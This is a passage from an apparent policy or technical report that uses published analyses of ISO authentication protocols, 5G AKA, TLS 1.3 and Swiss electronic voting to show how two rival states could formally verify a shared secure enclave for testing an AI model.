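Streebog was already in a standard. ISO/IEC's *IT Security techniques* (2018) lists it as the eleventh of its hash functions, and ISO/IEC has since confirmed that standard. So the table that kept Kuznyechik out is still in a published standard. A determined minority can keep an algorithm out, but removing one that is already in requires a new agreement. At Tel Aviv the French delegation noted that the group had no procedure for putting a doubtful algorithm in "quarantine". M and T could write such a procedure into their annex.

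The two states could also avoid arguments over where an algorithm's constants came from. First they would publish the program that turns a random seed into the constants. Each state would then pick a secret random number and hash it. After exchanging hashes, they would reveal their numbers and combine them into the seed. Neither state could steer the result, and both could rerun the program years later. They could encrypt the questions with one cipher from each state, applied one after the other with separate keys, so that an attacker would have to break both.

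### An authentication protocol and its repair

Confidence in a cipher's security rests on years of failed attacks, but a protocol verifier can sometimes prove a protocol secure in the symbolic model. The working group dealt with such proofs for ISO/IEC 9798, a standard for protocols in which two parties confirm each other's identity. In 2012 David Basin, Cas Cremers and Simon Meier, then at ETH Zurich, examined these protocols with a verifier and found many weaknesses.

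One was in a two-message protocol. Alice and Bob share a secret key `k`, which they use to compute a checksum, `mac`, that nobody else can forge. Each message contains the current time `t` and optional text `x`, and its checksum also covers the recipient's name:

| Message | Original protocol | Repaired protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alice to Bob | `t1, x1, mac((t1, Bob, x1), k)` | `t1, x1, mac((1, t1, Bob, x1), k)` |
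| 2. Bob to Alice | `t2, x2, mac((t2, Alice, x2), k)` | `t2, x2, mac((2, t2, Alice, x2), k)` |

In the original, the first message and the reply have the same form, so an attacker can intercept Bob's reply and deliver it to Alice over another connection where she is waiting for someone to start a new run. The time is current, the message names her and the checksum is correct, so she concludes that Bob has started a run when he was only answering one. Suppose the text in a first message names a container to open, while the text in a reply names one the sender has just sealed. If Bob reports that he has sealed container 7, Alice reads this as a request to open it.

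The property that fails is

`event(accepts1(Alice, Bob, x)) ==> event(sends1(Bob, Alice, x))`

which requires that if Alice accepts a first message from Bob, he sent it as a first message. In the repaired version the checksum covers the message's position, so a reply can no longer pass as an opening. The researchers also proposed including a label for the particular protocol, which stops an attacker from reusing a message in a different one. They gave machine-checked proofs for the repaired protocols, and the working group changed the standard.

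M and T need the same repair. In their original three-message protocol, the chip signs `(h, pkE)` in message 1 and `(h, n, r)` in message 3. Suppose `n` and `r` together are exactly as long as a public key, and nothing marks where `n` ends and `r` begins. M learns the score that some gardening questions produce, then generates key pairs until a public key ends in that score. With a two-byte score, this takes about 65,000 tries. M sends the enclave the gardening questions, with the rest of that public key as `n`. The enclave returns a signed string that T will accept as message 1, and T encrypts its weapons questions to a key that M controls.

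A verifier that treats `(h, pkE)` and `(h, n, r)` as different shapes would miss this attack. The earlier repair, `hash(n)`, happens to block it because M cannot choose a hash's value. Numbering the signed messages would block it even if a later version of the protocol dropped the hash.

### A template for submissions

SC 27 also has a standard for verifying protocols, ISO/IEC 29128, whose current edition, ISO/IEC 29128-1, dates from 2023. Under it, whoever submits a protocol must supply a formal specification, a model of the adversary, the security properties and evidence from the verification. The first three correspond to the protocol model, threat model and property list that M and T would need, so the two states could start from headings that an international committee has already accepted. M and T would still have to decide what goes under each heading, including whether the chip's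 maker counts as an adversary.

### Accepting another state's certificate

Governments also have a way to avoid repeating each other's checks. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which does not include China or Russia, a laboratory in one country evaluates a security product, a government body issues a certificate, and the other participants accept it. Evaluations range from level 1 to level 7, but participants generally recognise each other's certificates only up to level 2, or up to level 4 if the product follows a set of requirements that they developed together. A formal model of the product's security policy becomes mandatory only at level 6, so the arrangement does not require participants to accept each other's evaluations of such models.

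If even friendly governments limit recognition in this way, T is unlikely to accept M's certificate for a secret-handling enclave. T does not need a certificate for the protocol, because it can check the proof itself. Several teams have already separately analysed industry protocols such as TLS 1.3. The chip is harder to check, because a laboratory examines particular samples and often uses confidential design documents. To repeat the examination, T would need samples that M could not have selected or altered, and the maker's permission to read the design.

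## 5G authentication and TLS 1.3 as modelled by separate teams

M and T could agree on every word of their protocol and still get different results when they check it. A verifier checks a formal model, and two honest teams may translate the same prose into different models. This has happened with the protocol that phones use to log in to 5G networks and with TLS 1.3, the current version of TLS.

### How a phone logs in to a 5G network

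Organizations from rival states take part in 3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile phone standards. Its *Tdoc List* (2018), the record of an April 2018 meeting of its security group, includes proposals from Huawei, ZTE and China Mobile as well as from the American standards agency NIST.

Its login protocol 5G AKA connects a phone, a home network and a serving network. The home network is the company that supplied the SIM card, and the serving network is the company whose antenna the phone is using. Abroad, these are usually different companies. The SIM card and the home network share a secret key, `K`. In the June 2018 version of the standard, a normal login runs as follows:

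1. The phone encrypts its identity for the home network and sends it to the serving network, which adds its own name and forwards both.
2. The home network picks a random challenge. From the challenge and `K` it computes the correct response and a session key. It sends the serving network the challenge, the session key and a hash of the correct response.
3. The serving network passes the challenge to the phone. The phone uses `K` to check that the challenge is genuine and a counter to check that it is new, then computes the response and the session key.
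4. The serving network checks the response against the hash and forwards it to the home network, which confirms the login and reveals the subscriber's identity.

Afterwards the phone and the serving network encrypt their traffic with the session key, and the serving network knows whom to bill.

### Turning 722 pages into properties

In *A Formal Analysis of 5G Authentication* (2018), Basin, Radomirović and colleagues built a Tamarin model of this version from 722 pages across four 3GPP documents. In several places the standard requires one party to "authenticate" another, which can mean at least four things. The team chose a meaning for each claim from a scale by the computer scientist Gavin Lowe.

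| Level | What A knows after finishing a run, apparently with B |
|---|---|
| Aliveness | B has run the protocol before, perhaps with someone else |
| Weak agreement | B has run it with A, perhaps with different data |
| Non-injective agreement | B has run it with A, and both had the same data |
| Injective agreement | The same, and each of A's runs matches a separate run of B's |

Injective agreement is the one-to-one correspondence that M and T needed to stop M from picking the best of ten scores.

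The 5G standard did not require the phone and the serving network to agree on the session key, although the protocol's purpose is to establish one between them. Other goals were weaker than they sounded. One was that the home network should know that its subscriber is connected to the serving network that claims to have them. Taken literally, this requires only agreement on the serving network's name, which a connection from last year would satisfy. Basin and colleagues instead tested for injective agreement on the session key, because that key depends on both the serving network's name and a new random number.

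Several properties failed even when the attacker had no secret keys and no access to the channel between the networks. When a serving network handled two logins at once, it received the session keys in step 2 and the identities in step 4, and the standard did not guarantee that it would match them correctly. It might file an attacker's session key under someone else's name, and that person would get the bill.

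3GPP had introduced this flaw only in March 2018. In earlier drafts, the home network sent the identity together with the session key. As far as Basin and colleagues could tell, 3GPP moved the identity to step 4 so that a dishonest serving network could not learn who a subscriber was before the subscriber had responded. The change weakened authentication. The team proposed either that the home network repeat the encrypted identity from step 1 in its last message, or that the standard require the channel between the networks to tie each reply to its request.

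Tamarin took about five hours to run the whole analysis, but writing the strategies that guided it through the proofs took several person-months. M and T would have to do a similar amount of work for their first draft, but rechecking would then be quick enough to repeat for every later draft.

The team also found a way to track phones. An attacker records a challenge meant for one phone and later replays it to phones nearby. The intended phone recognises the challenge as genuine but old, and reports a synchronisation failure. Any other phone reports that the challenge is not genuine. The attacker can therefore tell when the intended phone is nearby again.

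The 5G standard promised privacy only against attackers who listen without transmitting, and Basin and colleagues proved that such attackers cannot trace subscribers. An active attack on privacy therefore does not violate the standard. One state could truthfully announce that 5G AKA had been proved private, and another that its privacy had been broken. Researchers were still proposing alternatives in 2025, such as the protocol in *Active Attack Resilience in 5G*.

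### A mix-up inside the home network

The standard divides the home network into an authentication server, which deals with serving networks, and a key store, which holds each subscriber's `K`. Basin and colleagues treated them as one party because they judged that very few security properties depended on the difference. Cremers and Dehnel-Wild (2019), in *Component-Based Formal Analysis of 5G-AKA*, modelled them separately, using an earlier draft of the standard. They found this attack:

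1. The attacker buys a SIM card from the victim's home network and extracts its key, `KB`. The attacker also records the encrypted identity that the victim's phone sends when it logs in.
2. The attacker starts two logins at about the same time, one by replaying the victim's encrypted identity and the other with the purchased SIM card.
3. For each login, the authentication server asks the key store for a challenge and keys.
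4. The key store's replies do not say which subscriber they are for. The server attaches the reply for the attacker's SIM card to the victim's login.
5. The serving network receives a session key under the victim's name. The attacker can compute that key from `KB`, and so can use the network as the victim.

The attack depends on timing and will not always work. It also doesn't let the attacker read the victim's own traffic. But every company involved has followed the draft correctly.

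In the three-party model, the home network looks up `K` and computes its reply in a single step. Because the lookup sends no message, Tamarin will never explore a run in which a lookup message goes to the wrong login, however much computing time it has.

Splitting the home network creates a channel between its two halves, and modellers must decide what that channel guarantees. The draft called for protection against eavesdropping, forgery and replay, so Cremers and Dehnel-Wild assumed that the attacker could not read or alter messages on the channel and that each message would arrive at most once. But a reply could still go to any login waiting for one, including the wrong one. This mix-up is possible if logins share a single long-running connection, but a modeller who assumed a new connection for every login would have ruled it out without noticing.

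| | Three-party model | Four-party model |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the standard | 15.1.0 | 0.7.0 |
| Home network | One party | Authentication server and key store |
| Recovery when counters disagree | Included | Left out |
| Tracking of subscribers | Included | Left out |

The four-party model could not have revealed the tracking attack, because it leaves out the synchronisation failure message on which the attack depends. Cremers and Dehnel-Wild write that analysing everything in one model did not yet seem feasible. M and T will probably also need several models, each covering a different part in more detail.

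The two teams were less independent than they look. Both used Tamarin, and Cremers and Dehnel-Wild mention in a footnote that both projects grew out of the same early three-party model. A bug in Tamarin or a misreading in that early model could have gone unnoticed in both. M and T would learn more from comparing their models if each wrote its first one without seeing the other's.

### 3GPP's response

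Cremers and Dehnel-Wild proposed that the authentication server put a new random number in each request and that the key store copy it into the reply. The serving network and the authentication server would do the same with a different number. The networks have to generate these numbers themselves. If the phone chose them, honest logins would no longer get mixed up, but an attacker could reuse a number and cause the mix-up again.

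Of the nine properties the researchers tested, two held in the original draft and five held with the random numbers added. All nine held once the researchers also included the serving network's name in the code that proves the challenge genuine.

*5G AKA analysis* (Dehnel-Wild and Cremers, 2018) made the flaw public that February, and Vodafone submitted a change to the standard. According to the researchers, some members of the security group replied that equipment makers could add their own protection and that the standard need not guarantee security. In April the Japanese operator NTT DOCOMO proposed a clarification. Nokia, supported by Huawei, said that another 3GPP document already dealt with the problem. DOCOMO and Deutsche Telekom answered that the document covered each hop between machines but not the connection from end to end.

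The security group wrote to the group responsible for such details and had no answer by the end of the meeting. 3GPP recorded the proposal as "not pursued", although some companies planned to draft new text for the next meeting. Cremers and Dehnel-Wild write that a company could still follow the June version of the standard and be insecure. Two other researchers had published a very similar attack on older phone networks in 2012, but 3GPP did not mention it in any of its replies.

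Much of this argument was about which documents belonged to the specification. M and T's annex would need a complete list of the documents it relies on, with a fingerprint for each. Otherwise either state could answer an attack by pointing to a rule in some other document.

### An attack on TLS 1.3 found in time

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published TLS 1.3 in August 2018. Several groups had analysed the drafts while the IETF could still change them, some using Tamarin or ProVerif. *A Cryptographic Analysis of the TLS 1.3 Handshake Protocol* (Dowling, Fischlin and colleagues, 2021) covers the full opening exchange and a shorter one for parties that already share a key.

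Cas Cremers, Marko Horvat, Sam Scott and Thyla van der Merwe published a Tamarin analysis of the tenth draft of TLS 1.3 in 2016. They added to their model a feature the IETF was planning, which let a server ask a client to prove its identity after the connection had opened. The feature was unsafe when a client reconnected with a key from an earlier visit. Suppose Alice has an account on Bob's server and also visits a malicious server run by Charlie.

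1. Alice connects to Charlie, and Charlie connects to Bob. Each connection leaves a key for later use, and Charlie arranges for both keys to have the same label.
2. When Alice reconnects to Charlie, Charlie reconnects to Bob and copies the random numbers from each connection into the other.
3. Bob asks for proof of identity, which is a signature on the opening messages. Charlie passes the request to Alice and her signature to Bob. The messages are the same in both connections, so Bob accepts Charlie as Alice.

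The two connections had different keys, but nothing Alice signed depended on either key. The IETF changed the draft so that the signature also covered a value computed from the connection's key.

### The Selfie attack

*Selfie*, by Drucker and Gueron (2019), described an attack that the earlier analyses had missed. TLS 1.3 lets two parties skip certificates if they have already agreed on a secret key by other means. Suppose T's ministry shares such a key with T's inspection post in M's country, and either can start a connection to the other. The ministry connects to the post to ask whether the seals are intact. M, which carries the traffic, sends the ministry's messages back to it. The ministry's own server holds the right key, so the connection succeeds.

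The ministry now believes it has reached the post, which may have lost power hours ago. If the ministry's server answers from last week's records, it will report that the seals are intact. M has not learned the key or read any of the conversation.

Drucker and Gueron say the attack is possible because TLS does not require the client and server to identify themselves explicitly in every message. The protocol relies on nobody else having the key, which is true in this example. Ruling out the attack also requires each key to have one fixed client and one fixed server.

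The design of TLS 1.3 made that extra assumption easy to overlook. *TLS 1.3*, a set of slides about the design, explains that the protocol merged keys agreed in advance with keys left over from earlier connections. A leftover key comes with roles, because one party was the client and the other was the server, but a key that two offices install by hand has none. A model that gives every key one client and one server is therefore right for leftover keys but excludes the Selfie attack on installed ones.

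*Searching for Selfie in TLS 1.3 with the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer* credits Drucker and Gueron with finding the Selfie attack by identifying a gap in the proofs. M and T should therefore pay some reviewers to read the assumptions and others to run the verifiers.

Nadim Kobeissi, who had worked on one of the earlier models, responded in *Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (Kobeissi, 2019). In a message announcing the article, Kobeissi argues that it was unsurprising that the teams missed the attack, because they had concentrated on attacks with much more damaging consequences. That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but a reader who sees "mutual authentication" on a list of proved properties will assume that it covers every use the standard permits.

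The IETF later published a way to install keys that can include both parties' names:

`k' = kdf(k, (client, server))`

Here `kdf` is a function that derives a new key. The ministry derives its key from (ministry, post) when it is the client and from (post, ministry) when it is the server. The keys differ, so a reflected connection fails.

The TLS working group has since set up a Formal Analysis Triage Team, a panel of specialists who advise on whether a proposed change needs a new formal analysis. Someone else still has to do the analysis. M and T would have to decide who pays for it, and whether a repair can take effect before the analysis is finished.

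### Comparing models before comparing proofs

If M's verifier reports a proof and T's reports an attack, the engineers can try T's attack in M's model one step at a time. If M's model forbids a step, they can look for the sentence in the protocol that justifies this. If it allows every step, the fault must be in the property or the verifier. When both verifiers report proofs, the models may still differ, but there is no attack to try. M and T should therefore compare their models first.

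| Part of the model | What both states should write down |
|---|---|
| Roles | Every component that sends or receives messages, and whether one machine can act as both client and server |
| Channels | Who can read or alter messages, and whether a message can get lost, arrive out of order or reach the wrong session |
| Keys | Every protocol and role that uses each key |
| Properties | The exact formula, with an example of a run that violates it |

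Key reuse is easy to miss because it often involves a protocol that nobody has modelled. 3GPP's *TS 33.501* (2026) still contains another login method, EAP-AKA', which uses the same key `K` as 5G AKA. Cremers and Dehnel-Wild left it out of their model and wrote that analysing the two together would be useful but far from trivial. M and T's chip could have the same problem if it used one signing key for their test and for other software.

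A property's name can also mislead. In the four-party model, the formula `agreement_UE_SEAF_ARPF` requires only that some serving network agree with the phone on which key store is involved. The name suggests that the phone, the serving network and the key store all agree, but the phone and that serving network could disagree about everything else, including who they are. The researchers combined many such small properties to establish stronger ones, but a negotiator who read only the names would think that each proof covered much more than it did.

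*TLS 1.3 modelled in Tamarin* sets the text of the standard beside the rules that model it and marks the passages left out, such as the part of TLS that handles error alerts. Readers can also compare the quoted text with the current draft. M and T could use the same layout in their annex, with either a rule or a note of omission beside every sentence of the protocol.

### Threat models with switches

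M and T may agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the chip's maker is honest. They can run the verifier without settling that question if they turn each possible compromise on or off in the model and check which properties hold under each combination. David Basin and Cas Cremers developed this approach in 2010 and used it to rank protocols, counting one as stronger than another if it withstands every attacker that the other withstands, and at least one more.

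The three-party study of 5G varied six assumptions. Five concerned whether the attacker knew `K`, the counter, the subscriber's identity or the home network's decryption key, or controlled the channel between the networks. The sixth was whether the phone and the serving network used a final exchange to confirm that they had the same session key. For each property, Basin and colleagues looked for a minimal set of assumptions that was enough to prove it.

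| Property | Sufficient assumptions |
|---|---|
| The home network can be sure it agrees with the phone on the session key | `K` is secret |
| The phone can be sure it agrees with the home network on the session key | `K` is secret, and the phone and serving network confirm the session key |
| The session key stays secret | `K` is secret, and the attacker does not control the channel between the networks |
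| The serving network can be sure it agrees with the phone on the session key | The same, and the channel also ties each reply to its request |

Six switches have 2^6, or 64, combinations, but M and T would not have to run the verifier 64 times for each property. An extra compromise never makes an attack harder, so one result can cover many combinations. Take the secrecy of the session key. The engineers prove it with `K` secret, the channel safe and the other four switches at their worst, which covers 2^4 = 16 combinations. They then look for an attack that needs only `K`. It will work in all 32 combinations in which the attacker knows `K`. An attack that needs only the channel covers another 32, of which 16 overlap with the first group:

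`16 + (32 + 32 - 16) = 64`

Three runs are therefore enough for this property. Basin and colleagues used a slightly different test, removing one assumption at a time while leaving the other switches at their worst-case settings, and looking for an attack. This shows that no assumption can be dropped from the set, but a different set might also be sufficient. Their analysis contained 124 statements for Tamarin to prove or refute.

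The states would have to define each switch carefully. In the four-party model, an attacker who could only read one of the internal channels broke six of the nine properties, even after the repair with random numbers. That access was enough to impersonate a network to the phone. Cremers and Dehnel-Wild warn that a country that built its police wiretaps by giving officers read access to such a channel would also let them impersonate a network.

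A switch also has to specify how many machines it covers. When the attacker controlled every serving network, only two of the nine properties held. When the attacker controlled all of them except the one the phone was using, and both repairs were in place, eight held and Tamarin could not finish checking the ninth. T might accept a threat model in which M controls every enclave except the one running the test. The results table would also need an entry for "no answer", so that neither state could count an unfinished check as a proof.

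In 2020 Guillaume Girol and colleagues applied the same approach to Noise, a framework for building protocols that let two parties agree on keys. WhatsApp and the private-network software WireGuard use protocols built with it. For each protocol, they computed the strongest attackers it could withstand. Some protocols that the Noise specification described as similar offered different protection, and in some situations a higher official security level gave worse security. M and T would do better to put the full table of results in their annex than a label such as "high security".

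Both states could sign such a table without agreeing on whether to trust the chip's maker. T might see that its questions stay secret only if the maker protects the signing key, and ask for a second chip from another manufacturer. The states would still have to agree on which switches to include, because the table has no results for unlisted compromises. The annex could let either state add a switch without the other's consent, since a state can test what happens if the maker cheats without believing that it will.

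## Swiss electronic voting, where a legal annex requires proofs

Switzerland has already written a threat model and a list of required properties into law. The cantons, Switzerland's member states, run elections and may offer internet voting only if the system meets federal rules. The detailed rules are in the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Verordnung der BK über die elektronische Stimmabgabe* (2022), an ordinance with a long technical annex. The annex names the parties to the voting protocol, specifies which of them the attacker controls and which properties must still hold, and requires two kinds of mathematical proof.

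That is roughly the content M and T need, although here one government wrote it for its own elections. Switzerland began online voting trials in 2004. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Partial revision of the Ordinance on Political Rights* (2022), an explanatory report on the new rules, 15 cantons have let some of their voters vote online, in more than 300 trials.

### How a voter checks a vote

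The annex assumes that malicious software may have infected the voter's computer. The voter therefore needs a way to notice if the computer changes the vote, and paper provides it:

1. Before the vote, the canton generates a secret code for every possible answer, different for each voter, and a printer sends each voter a sheet with the codes.
2. The voter enters a choice, and the computer encrypts it and sends it.
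3. Four servers called control components jointly work out the code for the encrypted choice, without learning the choice, and send it back.
4. The voter compares the code on the screen with the one on paper. If they match, the voter confirms the vote. If not, the voter can stop and vote by post or in person.

A computer that changes a voter's "yes" to "no" gets back the code for "no". It does not have the code for "yes", so it has to guess which code to display. The annex limits the attacker's chance of faking this confirmation to 0.1%, so a code needs at least 1,000 possible values.

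The Chancellery concedes in its report that this works only if voters compare their codes. Proofs about the protocol don't affect how many voters do. Suppose one in ten does, and malicious software changes 50 votes. The chance that nobody notices is about 0.9^50, or 0.5%. If the software changes only five votes, the chance is 59%.

### Who may count as honest

The annex calls the voter's check individual verifiability. It also requires universal verifiability, meaning auditors can confirm that the count includes every registered vote, unchanged, and no others. Votes must stay secret, nobody may learn partial results early, and nobody may cast a vote for a voter they don't control.

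Each property has its own threat model.

| Property | Parties that may count as honest |
|---|---|
| Individual verifiability | The canton's set-up computer, the printer, one control component in four |
| Universal verifiability | One control component in four, one auditor and that auditor's computer |
| Secrecy of votes and partial results | The set-up computer, the printer, the voter's device, one control component in four |
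| No votes in someone else's name | The set-up computer, the printer, one control component in four |

The attacker controls everyone else, including the other servers, most of the network and a significant share of the voters. These assumptions work like the switches in the 5G studies, except that the law fixes the settings for each property. For example, the law treats the voter's device as honest for secrecy but not for verifiability. The device sees the vote as the voter types it in, and the Chancellery decided that hiding the vote from it would make voting too difficult.

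The ordinance calls the honest parties "trustworthy", a term that the Swiss Federal Chancellery admits is surprising. It means that the protocol's designers may ignore attacks on those parties, not that anyone has found them reliable. The label therefore also identifies the machines that need the most protection.

### One honest component in four

The system may have several groups of control components, each with four members. The proofs must hold even if the attacker controls any three members of a group, and the designers may not assume which one is honest.

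That assumption is only as good as the differences between the four machines. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of taking over each of them, and the chances are independent. The chance of taking over all four is

`0.05^4 = 0.00000625`

or 1 in 160,000. But if there is also a 1% chance that a single flaw opens all four, the total risk is about 1%, and the other calculation hardly matters.

The annex therefore includes rules to keep the machines separate. Nobody with access to one may have access to another. The machines should be on different local networks, and their hardware, operating systems and monitoring should differ as far as possible. However, these rules do not call for four separately written voting programs, so one programming error could still affect all four machines.

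If all four fail together, the consequences differ by property:

- **Secrecy.** The key that decrypts the votes is split among the four. An attacker with all four parts can decrypt votes as they arrive.
- **Individual verifiability.** In the system that Switzerland was considering in 2019, the components also shared a secret for computing the codes. With that secret and an infected device, an attacker can record one vote and display the code for another.
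- **Universal verifiability.** The auditors check the count against the votes that the components registered. If all four supply the same false record, the auditors will confirm a correct count of the wrong votes.

Haines, Lewis and colleagues point out in *How not to prove your election outcome* that universal verifiability traditionally has to hold even if every server is dishonest. Swiss law sets a weaker requirement, which allows the system to work without a public list of encrypted votes.

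M and T could use a one-in-four rule better than Switzerland can, because each state could run two of the four components and would have to trust only its own, as with Simmons's chained signing devices. T would also want to copy the annex's rule that if a private company runs a whole group of control components, none of them counts as honest for the purpose of secrecy. By the same reasoning, four machines in M's data centre would give T no more protection than one.

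The arrangement only suits tasks that several machines can share, such as holding a key or recording how often M has run the test. The enclave that runs the model still has access to both the weights and the questions. Also, if a key can't be used with only three of its parts, that restriction applies to its owners as well as to attackers, so either state could block a test by claiming to have lost its part.

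### Valid proofs of false results

In 2018 Swiss Post, the national postal service, proposed that up to 100% of a canton's voters could use sVote 2.1, an electronic voting system made by Scytl. Swiss law required Swiss Post to publish the source code. Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague read the code and reported two serious flaws in March 2019.

The first was in the mixing. Before anyone decrypts the votes, a series of servers shuffles and re-encrypts them so that nobody can match a decrypted vote to a voter. Each server must then prove that the votes coming out are the ones that went in, without revealing the new order. It does this partly with commitments, which let the server fix a value without showing it and prevent it from changing that value later.

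That last guarantee failed, as Lewis, Pereira and Teague, in *Ceci n’est pas une preuve*, explained. A small example shows how. To commit to a value `a`, the server picks a random number `r` and publishes

`c = 8^r · 2^a (mod 23)`

For `a = 2` and `r = 5`, the commitment is 18. The server opens it by revealing both numbers, and anyone can repeat the calculation. A server operator who knows that 8 is 2^3 can rewrite the commitment as 2^(3r + a). Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so only the remainder of `3r + a` after division by 11 matters. That remainder is 6 both for `r = 5` and `a = 2` and for `r = 1` and `a = 3`, so the operator can open the same commitment to show a 3 instead of a 2.

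When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, nobody can find the exponent that links the two bases, so the commitment is safe as long as nobody knows that exponent from the start. But the code that Lewis (2019) showed in a talk created each base by raising a known number to a random exponent, and the server running the code could keep those exponents. In a demonstration, Lewis, Pereira and Teague fed in votes for options 2, 2, 3 and 7. The votes came out as 2, 3, 3 and 7, and the system's verification accepted the proof.

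The second flaw was in how the system turned interactive proofs into standalone documents. In many cryptographic proofs, the prover sends some opening values, the verifier replies with a random challenge, and the prover answers it. To avoid this exchange, the prover can compute the challenge as a hash of its own opening values. This is safe only if the hash also covers the whole statement the prover wants to prove.

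Take one of the proofs that the voter's device had to supply. It shows that `F = E^k`, where `k` is the device's secret and `K = g^k` is public. The device picks a random `a`, sets `B1 = g^a` and `B2 = E^a`, and computes

`c = hash(K, F, B1, B2)`

`z = a + ck`

One of the verifier's checks is that `E^z = B2 · F^c`. Because the hash does not include `E`, a cheating prover can choose `F` and `B2` freely, compute `c` and `z`, and then solve this equation for `E`. The check passes even though `F` is not `E^k`. If the hash had included `E`, choosing it last would have changed the challenge `c`, and `z` would no longer have matched it.

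The proof of correct decryption had the same weakness. Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019), in *How not to prove your election outcome*, showed that a server could produce a seemingly valid proof for a decryption that differed from the real vote. This attack was cruder than the first because it turned valid votes into nonsense, which officials might notice.

### Why earlier reviews had missed the flaws

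The later paper by Haines and colleagues, which has the same main title, adds attacks on the voter's codes. The flaws were in different places:

| Flaw | Where it was | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| The mixing server could know the secret exponents | The code that created the bases; the specification did not make anyone show how they arose | Change votes during mixing |
| The hash left out part of the statement | The specification and the code | Replace valid votes with nonsense |
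| The device's proofs did not add up to proof of a valid vote | The protocol | Submit a partly invalid vote and still receive all but one of the expected codes |
| One control component could substitute a code | The protocol, if someone had chosen its parameters maliciously | Deceive the voter and still pass the audit |

The third attack worked either under one reading of an ambiguous specification or with the help of one dishonest component. The fourth also needed only one dishonest component. The law already required individual verifiability to hold even if only one component was honest, so a system with a flaw that one dishonest component could exploit fell far short of the requirement.

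The system did come with a security proof, but that report analysed a different decryption proof from the one in the protocol specification. Haines and colleagues found that the report's version seemed to be correct, but Scytl had programmed the specification's version, so the security proof did not cover the protocol that would be run.

Other parts relied on published proofs whose conditions sVote did not meet. One framework was secure if the prover received the statement in advance, but in sVote the prover could choose it. A protocol verifier would probably not have helped find the first two flaws, since the symbolic model usually treats commitments and proofs of this kind as perfect.

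The official reviews were also poorly arranged, because the cantons had to commission the certification of their own systems or leave this to the system's operator. The Swiss Federal Chancellery concluded that these reviews "have not been effective", since outsiders found significant flaws that the certifiers had missed. Four cantons had used an earlier version of sVote since 2016. It was certified for up to half of the voters and contained one of the same flaws.

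Swiss Post also asked readers of the code to sign an agreement restricting when they could publish what they found. Lewis and her colleagues declined to sign, used copies that were circulating online, and told Swiss Post of their findings as a courtesy. A system used for a state election in New South Wales, Australia, had one of the same weaknesses. Haines and colleagues credit the Swiss publication rule for the discovery.

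### The rules after 2019

No canton used Swiss Post's system, sVote, in the May 2019 referendum or the October elections, and Swiss Post withdrew it in mid-2019. The canton of Geneva withdrew the only other system. The government then consulted academics, cantons and political parties before the new ordinance took effect in July 2022.

The Swiss Federal Chancellery now requires both a symbolic proof and a cryptographic proof that the protocol has the listed properties under the listed assumptions. A cryptographic (or computational) proof shows that anyone who could break the protocol could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard to solve, without assuming that ciphers are perfect. The ordinance allows these proofs to rely on widely used assumptions about which problems are too hard. It does not require a program to check either proof.

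Several clauses would have exposed the flaws of 2019. The proofs must refer directly to the protocol description that the programmers work from, which rules out proving one protocol and building another. Instructions must be precise enough that every permitted way of following them meets the requirements. The auditors' software must normally come from a different developer than most of the system. When the operator compiles the published source code, at least two witnesses from different institutions must confirm that the evidence is sound, unless technical methods confirm it.

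The Chancellery itself now commissions independent experts to examine the protocol, the software, the infrastructure and its resistance to intruders. Cryptographers must examine the protocol before its first use, again after two to three years, after every change to it, and when new research affects its security. The results are public. Anyone may study the code and publish any faults they find, and the code's owner may take legal action only over commercial use or use in a real vote.

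Haines, Pereira and Teague, who had been among the critics, later examined the new system for the Chancellery. They questioned how its control components checked the public key that encrypts the votes. An attacker who controlled the voter's software, the voting server and one control component could make the other components accept an invalid key, and the votes would be invalid once decrypted. The honest components checked that the canton's set-up computer had signed the key, but this did not prevent the attack. The flaw was in the implementation, not in the protocol.

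To offer online voting, a canton needs a basic licence from the federal government, which usually covers several votes, and then the Chancellery's authorisation for each vote. Online voting may be open to at most 30% of a canton's voters and 10% of the country's, not counting citizens abroad and people whose disabilities prevent them from voting secretly without help. The Chancellery reviews these limits as experience grows.

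### The system in 2025 and 2026

Examiners inspected Swiss Post's infrastructure in September and October 2025. They found high compliance overall but two violations of the rules on physical access to the control components, according to a report for the Swiss Federal Chancellery. These violations matter because the proofs assume that an attacker cannot reach all four components.

In the worst failure so far, the canton of Basel-Stadt could not decrypt 2,048 electronic votes on 8 March 2026. PCtipp's *Zulassungen für die Abstimmung vom 14. Juni 2026 erteilt* (2026) attributes this to irregularities in the canton's handling of PIN-protected USB sticks, and reports that Swiss Post's system was not involved. Nobody altered or read the votes, so the properties in the table above held, but the people who cast them lost their vote. The ordinance treats availability as a risk for cantons to assess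 and does not require the protocol's proofs to cover it.

Basel-Stadt suspended its trials until the end of 2026. St. Gallen, Graubünden and Thurgau reviewed their own procedures, added safeguards such as other types of storage device, and received permission for the vote on 14 June.

In July, Swiss Post invited hackers to attack a copy of the system for almost three weeks. It confirmed six of the 85 reports it received, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026). The most serious problem could have made the voting server unavailable but would not have endangered the votes. Swiss Post paid about 38,000 francs in rewards. The results come from Swiss Post itself, and this kind of test looks for ways into the servers, so it would not reveal an error in a mathematical proof. Five cantons plan to offer online voting on 29 November, according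 to cash.ch's *Bei E-Voting wollen Post und Swisscom künftig zusammenarbeiten*.

### Rivals without a Chancellery

The Swiss arrangement depends on the Chancellery, an office that both sides of any dispute have to obey. It writes the annex, chooses the examiners and can refuse permission for the next vote. It can also exempt a canton that gives good reasons from a requirement. M and T have no such office, and neither would let the other grant itself exemptions.

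The annex also relies on trust in the government in places where T could not trust M. The canton runs the set-up computer that generates the codes, and the annex allows this computer to be treated as honest for three of the four properties. The printer sees every code, so if it worked with infected devices, it could help them show each voter the expected codes. Swiss voters can hold a canton to account through courts and elections. T has no similar hold over M, so an annex between them would have to avoid relying on a trusted set-up or divide the set-up between the two states.

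If the Chancellery suspends online voting, the election still goes ahead because people can vote by post or at a polling station. M and T would have no such alternative unless they had agreed on a backup protocol.

The new rules came more than three years after the first report in March 2019, even with only one government in charge, and two governments could take longer.

The Swiss practice of publishing assumptions would transfer well. M and T could list the parties assumed to be honest for each property, as the Swiss do, and outsiders could check whether the proofs use the same list. M and T could also protect researchers who report faults, and publish the protocol and the enclave's code without revealing the weights or the questions.

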